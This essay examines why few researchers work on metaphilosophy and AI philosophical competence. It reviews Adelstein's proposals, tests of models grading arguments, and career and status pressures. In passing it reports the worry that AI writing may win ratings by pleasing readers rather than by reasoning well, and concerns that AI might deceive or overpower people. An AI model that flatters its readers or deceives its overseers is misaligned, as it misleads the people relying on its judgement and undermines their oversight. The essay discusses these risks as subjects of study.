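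Adelstein is optimistic partly because philosophers rarely need experiments, so AI could make progress quickly. He also expects a world with superintelligence to have an enormous amount of intellectual labour for inventing better training methods. His third reason is an analogy with evolution, which selected people for reproduction and not for philosophy. People still know things they can't check directly, such as that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago, so developers who deliberately aimed at clear thinking should do better than evolution. The analogy is less convincing for hard questions, because philosophers dispute many of the answers that Adelstein thinks people know.

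Adelstein is unsure whether a superintelligence would be very good at philosophy. Careful reasoning might only make an AI's beliefs consistent, so an AI that started from the wrong intuitions could end up with beliefs that are consistent but wrong. If future models only became like very sharp human philosophers, he would expect sensible decisions but also the loss of most of the future's potential value, because human philosophers disagree so much.

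He therefore discusses two deliberate methods. In the first, human philosophers would grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, without marking them down for disagreeing, and developers would use the grades to improve the AIs. The improved AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on graders being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce, as many people can see that Derek Parfit was a very good philosopher without being able to match him.

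Dai doubts that people are good at this even in the first round. Adelstein concedes that the ability might run out in later rounds, and that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well, in which case the process would never lead to a single answer. Errors could also build up. If each round had a 90% chance of going right, the chance that the first ten all went right would be only about 35%. Fin Moorhouse, interviewing Adelstein for Forethought's podcast, was also sceptical that AIs grading AIs would work as well as it needs to.

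Adelstein credits the second method to Carl Shulman and calls it arguably the most promising. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, for example by giving more weight to intuitions or to simplicity. They would test all the AIs on verifiable questions in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then put the unverifiable questions to the ones that did best.

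Adelstein admits that the best way to reason about verifiable questions may not be the best way to reason about unverifiable ones, and that getting ethics right may depend on starting with the right intuitions. The test may also fail to distinguish between AIs with different philosophical views, since an AI that one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and an AI that two-boxes could be equally good at proving theorems and forecasting elections. Adelstein suggests combining the views of several top performers and trusting them where they agree, but AIs that had learned from the same human writing could all make the same mistake.

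Adelstein's essay is a weak reason to neglect the problem, because even Adelstein wants developers to train models to stop giving sloppy philosophical answers and to design tests of their philosophical ability.

### What the tests have found

Philosophy has no answer key for checking a model's conclusions, so *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can judge arguments. It contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Human experts scored each critique from 0 to 1, both overall and on features such as clarity and correctness, and models then scored the same critiques.

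One of the texts claims to derive a moral conclusion from pure facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what someone believes. The second premise introduces the moral claim, because anyone who says that all her beliefs are true endorses her moral beliefs too. Three human raters gave the critique between 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

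To rank the models, the researchers compared pairs of critiques of the same text. If the human scores were 0.9 and 0.3, a model lost 0.6 points for reversing the order, 0.3 for a tie, and nothing for the right order. GPT-5 did best, with an average loss of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random scoring. Newer and larger models generally beat older and smaller ones, so the ability to judge arguments seems to improve as models get better in general.

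GPT-5 still fell short of the experts. On a second measure, based on the scores themselves, its average loss against Emery Cooper's ratings was 0.208 on 209 critiques, while Caspar Oesterheld's was 0.139. Cooper and colleagues concluded that the best models were beginning to approach expert performance.

The "thinking" modes that companies added to their models made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1's loss fell from 0.090 to 0.086 with thinking on, but Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112, and both changes were small compared with the margin of error. The researchers' best guess is that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where they can check the answers, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy. This lends some support to Dai's suspicion that the same methods won't work equally well in every field. AI has since proved famous conjectures in mathematics,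 where a computer can check a formal proof line by line, but people have no agreed way to confirm a similar advance in philosophy.

The models in this test date from 2025 and are now well behind the best. Cooper also supplied most of the human ratings, and the tested models may have used style as a cue, since models wrote a disproportionate share of the weak critiques.

The experts' ratings are some evidence against Dai's claim that people can't recognise good philosophy. Up to six people separately rated a sample of 52 critiques, then spent seven or eight hours meeting to discuss their differences. Only three large disagreements remained, and raters who disagreed with each other about a critique's conclusion could still agree on how strong the critique was. But they were a small group working on one project, and philosophers from different traditions might find it harder to agree.

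*ArgBench* (2026), a set of 46 tasks that involve understanding or producing arguments, covers a wider range of skills. Judging the quality of arguments was the hardest of the five skills for the models tested, although they did better when they wrote out their reasoning first.

AI did better when people rated its own philosophical writing. In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 philosophy students and scholars, who rated answers from AI and from 11 philosophers with PhDs without knowing which were which. On a five-point scale, the AI's average rose from 2.85 in 2023 (GPT-3.5) to 3.75 in 2024 (GPT-4) and 4.35 in 2025 (GPT-4.5). The philosophers' averages were 3.45, 3.82 and 3.91. In 2025 the AI also scored higher than the philosophers for originality, 3.8 to 3.6, although the raters insisted in interviews that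 AI lacked originality.

The AI may have written better philosophy, or it could have become better at pleasing readers, which is what Dai fears. The panel was small and included many students. The researchers paid the experts 40 yuan (about $6) a year, so the experts may not have done their best work.

Experts who review AI work closely can rate it much lower. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two human researchers reviewed papers by AI agents and gave them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both rejections. One reviewer complained that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. These were only two papers, and on machine learning rather than philosophy, but the reviewers were criticising the kind of judgement that philosophers also need.

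Claude wrote most of an article published in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, with the journal's knowledge, as Simon Goldstein describes in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*. Goldstein supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors, so the article is better evidence of what Claude can do under close supervision than of what it can do alone. The journal has since decided to ban AI-authored work, as Daily Nous reported in *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*.

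The *AI Philosophy Competition*, which Forethought funds, is a broader test. It invited essays written mainly by AI, with a deadline of 31 October 2026. The judges include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, and the results are due at the end of January 2027. Entrants had to explain how they produced each essay, which may help show how much special effort a good essay took. Of the $11,000 in prizes, $5,000 is for creative methods. One commenter hoped to see methods that would still make a difference in five years, but expected the winners to work around weaknesses that AI companies will probably fix anyway.

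## Do training, careers and status steer people away?

Many people never come across metaphilosophy as a problem to work on, or they do and find that other work offers better prospects. Either way, they never have to decide whether it is hopeless or whether AI will take care of it. Causes like these could explain the neglect without showing that the problem deserves it.

### A long path and a rare set of beliefs

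In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai describes his path from science to metaphilosophy in four steps. He thought each step had lost 90–99% of the people who had come that far. At those rates, between 1 in 10,000 (0.1⁴) and 1 in 100 million (0.01⁴) of the people who start with science would reach metaphilosophy.

That range is wide enough to fit almost any number of researchers. The percentages are also impressions, and someone who has already asked what lies behind science and probability is probably more likely than most to ask again. Still, with losses this large, it is unsurprising that curiosity alone brings few people to metaphilosophy. The losses don't explain why so few arrive through AI safety, because someone who worries about AI giving bad moral advice can skip the earlier steps. If one step with Dai's losses separated AI safety from metaphilosophy, between 11 and 110 of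 the 1,100 full-time equivalents in AI safety in 2025 would be working on metaphilosophy, but the real number is probably a few.

Some people don't follow Dai's reasoning as far as metaphilosophy because they think he made a mistake earlier. One commenter objected to his deriving probability theory from decision theory, which is more complicated because it also has to represent how much an agent values each outcome. Others find enough to do on less abstract questions. Another commenter thought that many people in AI safety know little game theory, that those who know it can argue about particular thought experiments forever, and that hardly anyone who accepts a theory like Dai's wonders how its inventors came up with it.

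Dai pinned a post to his Twitter profile saying that when he first heard of superintelligence, he hoped it would answer his favourite philosophical problems, then wondered how to make sure it answered them correctly. He asked whether anyone else had reacted this way, and after 13,000 views nobody had said yes. But AI Impacts' essay competition, which offered money, drew 90 entries, which suggests that temperament isn't the whole explanation for why so few people work on these problems.

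Another commenter thought Dai's concern would occur only to people who believed that superhuman AI is coming, that good design will decide whether it turns out very well or very badly, and that the first such AIs will set the rules for the rest of civilisation's future. LessWrong was once perhaps the only community where this combination of beliefs was common. Even there, people might look for the foundations of good thinking under another name, such as concept formation. The commenter's example was the AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber, who came to see data compression as the source of intellectual progress and told philosophers to catch up with computer science.

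If the main obstacle were that few people hold the relevant beliefs, interest in metaphilosophy should have grown as more people began to take advanced AI seriously. The AI safety field nearly tripled in size between 2022 and 2025, but metaphilosophy has gained little from that growth. This evidence isn't decisive, because the belief that the first AIs will permanently determine the future may have become less common as the field grew.

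Another commenter doubted there was much to explain, because most ideas that one person promotes without an institution get little uptake, whatever their merits. Comparing metaphilosophy with other proposals by well-known LessWrong authors could test this. If most of those also attracted less than one full-time researcher, Dai's experience would be ordinary. It would still be odd for a problem he considers so important to depend on one author.

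### Academic careers

A former philosophy graduate student thought, in a comment, that a few hundred of the roughly 10,000 people who start graduate school each year got there by Dai's path. In the commenter's account, these people ask more and more basic questions until they decide they will never answer them all, then settle for good publications in some sub-field.

The commenter had noticed incentives to impress employers by being dogmatic. One professor had a cynical theory that authors who find an interesting flaw in their own argument should not mention it in the paper. On this theory, the reviewers will notice the flaw, see a chance to write an easy paper about it, and be more inclined to recommend publication.

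Philosophers who already care about AI describe similar pressures. The philosopher who guessed that about 50 colleagues engage with AI safety or effective altruism works at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. In late 2025 he split his research time about evenly between essays on AI scaling (how models improve with more computing power) and philosophical work on the long-run future. He suspected that the philosophy was more important, but progress on it was harder to show, fewer people were asking for it, and his job required research that others found useful. Dai had suggested to him that many people without philosophical training could do the scaling work.

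Another philosopher, who had moved to AI safety full time, seriously considered working on the kinds of problems on Dai's list but chose something else. Answering any one of them would probably take a book that few people would read, and its author probably wouldn't be confident of the answer. Derek Parfit spent decades on *On What Matters*, trying to settle the main questions of ethics, and convinced very few colleagues. AI researchers didn't seem to want such work either.

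The job market may now be changing. Meyvis (2026), in *AI and the job market for philosophers*, commented on an analysis of how AI features in philosophy job advertisements. The philosopher Brian Leiter expected many weak appointments. Meyvis agreed that almost no philosophers have all the expertise the work requires, but was more hopeful about the hires because almost nobody else has it either. If careers are the main obstacle, more philosophers should take up AI within a few years of these jobs appearing. If they did so but still ignored philosophical method, that would count against the explanation.

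### Do philosophers underestimate philosophy?

In a later LessWrong post, Dai suggested that philosophers tend to underestimate how hard their subject is. In Dai's view, they show little interest in metaphilosophy or AI philosophical competence, and don't seem worried that hard philosophical problems will delay AI alignment. They also propose new answers to old questions very confidently, rarely spend long attacking their own ideas, and rarely argue that confusion is the right response, except sometimes in ethics. The possible causes Dai gave were ordinary human overconfidence, academic norms that don't reward modesty, and self-selection, if people who find philosophy very hard tend to leave the profession.

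Dai attributes the lack of interest in metaphilosophy to overconfidence, so he can't also use that lack of interest as evidence of overconfidence. His evidence has to come from how philosophers treat their own ideas, and two academics disputed his account of that.

Simon Goldstein replied that most philosophers take the difficulty seriously, and that papers sound confident by stylistic convention. When Dai asked for examples, Goldstein didn't know of anyone who had switched to metaphilosophy because their original problems were too hard, although he thought people often take up metaethics out of frustration with ethics. He had stopped working on dynamic semantics, a theory of linguistic meaning, partly because he no longer expected it to do much better than its rivals. But he thought few of his friends had given up a project because they decided the approach was wrong.

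The other academic thought that philosophers often do give up on projects, but that nobody wants to publish a paper that only retracts earlier claims. Hilary Putnam was famous for changing his mind about basic questions in metaphysics, and Wesley Salmon abandoned his account of causal explanation after Philip Kitcher raised counterexamples. The academic had also written a paper on the methods of their research area, and thought many colleagues become more interested in method with experience. A commenter added that David Chalmers, when asked, had given no theory of consciousness more than a 30% chance of being right.

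Dai thought that people who turn to the methods of one field, such as metaethics, stop too early. Metaethical problems have gone unsolved for centuries, so he wondered why these people don't go on to study how metaethicists reason.

The replies weaken the claim that philosophers are unusually overconfident, but a few famous reversals can't show what is typical. A survey could ask philosophers how likely their published views are to be correct. If Dai is right, most would give high probabilities, and those who gave lower ones would be more interested in philosophical method.

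### Other work comes first

Two of the four people Dai asked privately, Persons C and D, raised no objection to metaphilosophy itself but put other AI safety work first. Person D cited a comparative advantage in intent alignment, meaning they give up less by working on alignment than on metaphilosophy.

Person D's reasoning can be right for Person D, but a field that recruits mainly from machine learning will have many people who can truthfully say the same, and that can leave nobody working on the problem. If comparative advantage were the main explanation, trained philosophers who joined AI safety would tend to choose metaphilosophy. The two philosophers with reservations about Dai's list didn't, and Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic to work on alignment.

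Connor Leahy called metaphilosophy "important, but not (as) urgent". He expected everyone to die unless people made very rapid progress on AI safety and regulation, and found it hard to justify more than some late-night or weekend thought about philosophy. But he thought a few more years or decades would allow real progress on metaphilosophy, together with better institutions and global coordination.

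Dai answered that extinction isn't the worst possible outcome. From a selfish point of view, he was a bit more scared of surviving into a dystopia run by an only narrowly aligned AI. He also argued that campaigners mostly ask for a slowdown because AI might deceive or overpower people. If researchers solve that problem quickly, or seem to, the slowdown will end before anyone has used it to work on philosophy. Leahy granted that regulation was only a partial solution but thought it would gain a worthwhile amount of time.

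Urgency may explain some of the neglect in 2023, but it doesn't explain the earlier neglect. LessWrong's index page, *Meta-Philosophy*, goes back to 2010, when far fewer people expected AGI soon, and Dai was already its main contributor. Urgency would be a better explanation if people who expect AGI to take decades were more likely to work on metaphilosophy than those who expect it within a few years.

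Leahy also worried about seeming weird. He would rather use listeners' limited patience for strange ideas on practical policies. When Dai asked whether raising metaphilosophy had ever backfired on him, Leahy didn't describe a real case. He imagined explaining it to a politician worried about job losses and to a young person unable to afford housing. AI safety grew despite sounding strange to most people. Fear of seeming weird would be a stronger explanation if people lost funding or influence for talking publicly about metaphilosophy.

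### No agenda and few mentors

Leahy's last practical reason was that the subject had no good institutions, norms, groups or funding. Dai saw this as an opportunity. Will Aldred, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2024, was more specific. He found Dai's case persuasive but had a hard time imagining anyone moving into the area, for three reasons:

- The problem had no research agenda with defined subproblems, only the overall task of getting advanced AI to do philosophy well.
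- Training programmes such as MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, had no place for people who wanted to try it.
- Money and status were drawing promising people into experimental work on intent alignment. Anyone who struck out alone needed initiative, savings and some indifference to status.

Others have made similar complaints since. In late 2025, a LessWrong commenter pointed out that training programmes find it harder to select for philosophical skill than for engineering skill, because philosophers get worse feedback. The commenter also thought that expertise in training large models can earn people a lot of money and respect, while getting better at philosophy impresses only a small and unusual group. Another had recently met two people who did work they didn't believe in because theoretical jobs were so scarce, and who had more or less burned out.

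Dai told Aldred that these were real obstacles, but the bottleneck could just as well be a lack of social proof, meaning visible signs that other people think the problem is worth working on. His posts usually got upvotes but few supporting comments, so he didn't know who agreed with him. He couldn't remember a professional philosopher saying publicly that AI might be relatively bad at philosophy. He wanted grant-makers to fund the work and to say so publicly.

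If Dai is right, endorsements from respected people should be enough to bring in researchers, whereas Aldred's view implies that they will mostly produce more discussion until someone also provides projects, supervisors and salaries. Forethought has since supplied some endorsement and some practical support, so its example doesn't show which explanation is right. A mentored programme introduced with few other changes would be a better test. In 2023, someone from AI Safety Camp, which runs projects for newcomers, invited Dai to suggest a metaphilosophy topic, so people to lead projects may be scarcer than programmes to host them.

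### Dai's own efforts

One commenter told Dai that anyone who wants a new field has to build it. The commenter said Eliezer Yudkowsky had attracted people to "rationality" with long essay series, fan fiction and spin-off organisations, despite what the commenter saw as few intellectual results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had drawn some researchers into theoretical alignment by steadily publishing papers, but much of the work never passed peer review, so it missed people who wanted academic recognition. Alignment teams at AI companies had offered good salaries, conventional publications and practical applications. The commenter thought Dai could have gained at least a small following by publishing regular progress reports between the ages of 35 and 45.

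The dates in *Meta-Philosophy* give the criticism some support. Dai's main posts on the subject appeared in July 2010, April 2013, February 2019 (two on the same day) and September 2023. Inertia and unfamiliarity with running a prize also contributed to his reluctance to fund one. Another commenter recommended hiring an organiser and holding regular retreats to find a few clear thinkers, which had worked well for them.

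Weak field-building can explain why few people followed Dai, but not why nobody else took the lead. Stronger field-building may not have been enough anyway, since agent foundations had an institute, a research agenda and years of papers, and still has very few researchers. The commenter's explanation would be more plausible if a more energetic organiser gathered a lasting group around metaphilosophy without first making a breakthrough.

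### Yudkowsky's influence

In late 2025, Dai traced part of the problem to Yudkowsky's early influence on AI safety and listed three beliefs that he thought had done lasting damage. The first was that the main plan should be to build a friendly AI before someone else built an unfriendly one. The second was that metaethics was solved and questions about values could wait, which left decision theory as the most important open philosophical problem. The third was that academic philosophers were bad at their jobs but philosophical problems weren't very hard, so alignment researchers could solve them along the way.

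Dai had argued against the race from the beginning, but less strongly against the other two beliefs. He thought this might be because he had benefited from them. They made his existing interest in decision theory look central to AI safety, and he had found a community that took his ideas seriously.

One commenter defended much of the old approach, arguing that academic philosophers lacked the right tools and that theoretical computer science now makes some of their problems tractable. The commenter agreed that researchers shouldn't dismiss real puzzles, but warned that endless scepticism can stop them from developing any new idea. Another commenter thought it easier to teach philosophy to alignment researchers than to redirect established academics, whose profession publishes slowly and rewards other things.

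Yudkowsky's influence may explain why decision theory attracted more people than metaphilosophy. It is a less convincing explanation for the choices of people who came to AI safety later through machine learning or policy. If his influence were the main reason so few people work on metaphilosophy, people who had never read him should be more interested in it than his readers are, but most of the public discussion has taken place on the forum he founded.

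### A fusion company without physicists

Dai compared AI companies to a fusion project that employs only engineers. He suspected that the companies might be avoiding professional philosophers because of bioethics, where he thought philosophers' oversight had gone badly. His example was the ban during the COVID pandemic on human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. He took the lack of good oversight as a sign that civilisation wasn't ready for advanced AI, not as permission for alignment researchers to rely on their own philosophical beliefs.

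The comparison is imperfect, as Dai partly acknowledged. Physicists have settled theories that a fusion company can apply, while philosophers would bring their disagreements with them. Some AI companies have hired a few philosophers. If a lack of philosophers is a major cause of the neglect, those companies should start producing more work on philosophical competence than their rivals. If the philosophers they hired mostly work on other things, hiring was not the main obstacle.

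### Illegible problems

Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, offered a more general explanation. A problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to deploy an AI while it remains unsolved. They may deploy an AI despite an illegible problem because they can't easily see or understand it. Dai argued that such problems are also likely to be illegible to researchers and funders, who therefore neglect them.

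Dai had repeatedly asked for more philosophers in alignment, yet he felt bad when Carlsmith moved to Anthropic. While trying to work out why, he concluded that work on legible problems, those that leaders understand, can do harm. If leaders will wait for a solution to problem A but don't understand problem B, then solving A in three years instead of six gives the world three fewer years to solve B. Making B legible would be almost as good as solving it, because leaders would then wait for that solution too.

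Commenters on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* doubted that leaders would wait for even the problems they understood to be solved. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's Grok chatbot had called itself "MechaHitler". The same commenter suspected that people neglect many obscure problems for good reason. Elsewhere, a critic told Dai that AI companies wouldn't use a solution to metaphilosophy even if they were given one, because it wouldn't be profitable.

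These objections mostly concern what would happen if the problem became legible. As an explanation of neglect, illegibility can also easily become another way of saying that people don't pay attention. Someone could test the explanation by carefully describing the problem to researchers and funders who hadn't met it before, then seeing whether they changed their plans. Dai has conceded that his own efforts have had limited reach beyond LessWrong, so many researchers and funders probably haven't heard a good explanation of the problem. The topic did reach Forethought's podcast in June 2026, along with a discussion of how status games distort morally important decisions. But Leahy, Aldred and Person D already understood the problem and thought it important, and none of them had made it their main work.
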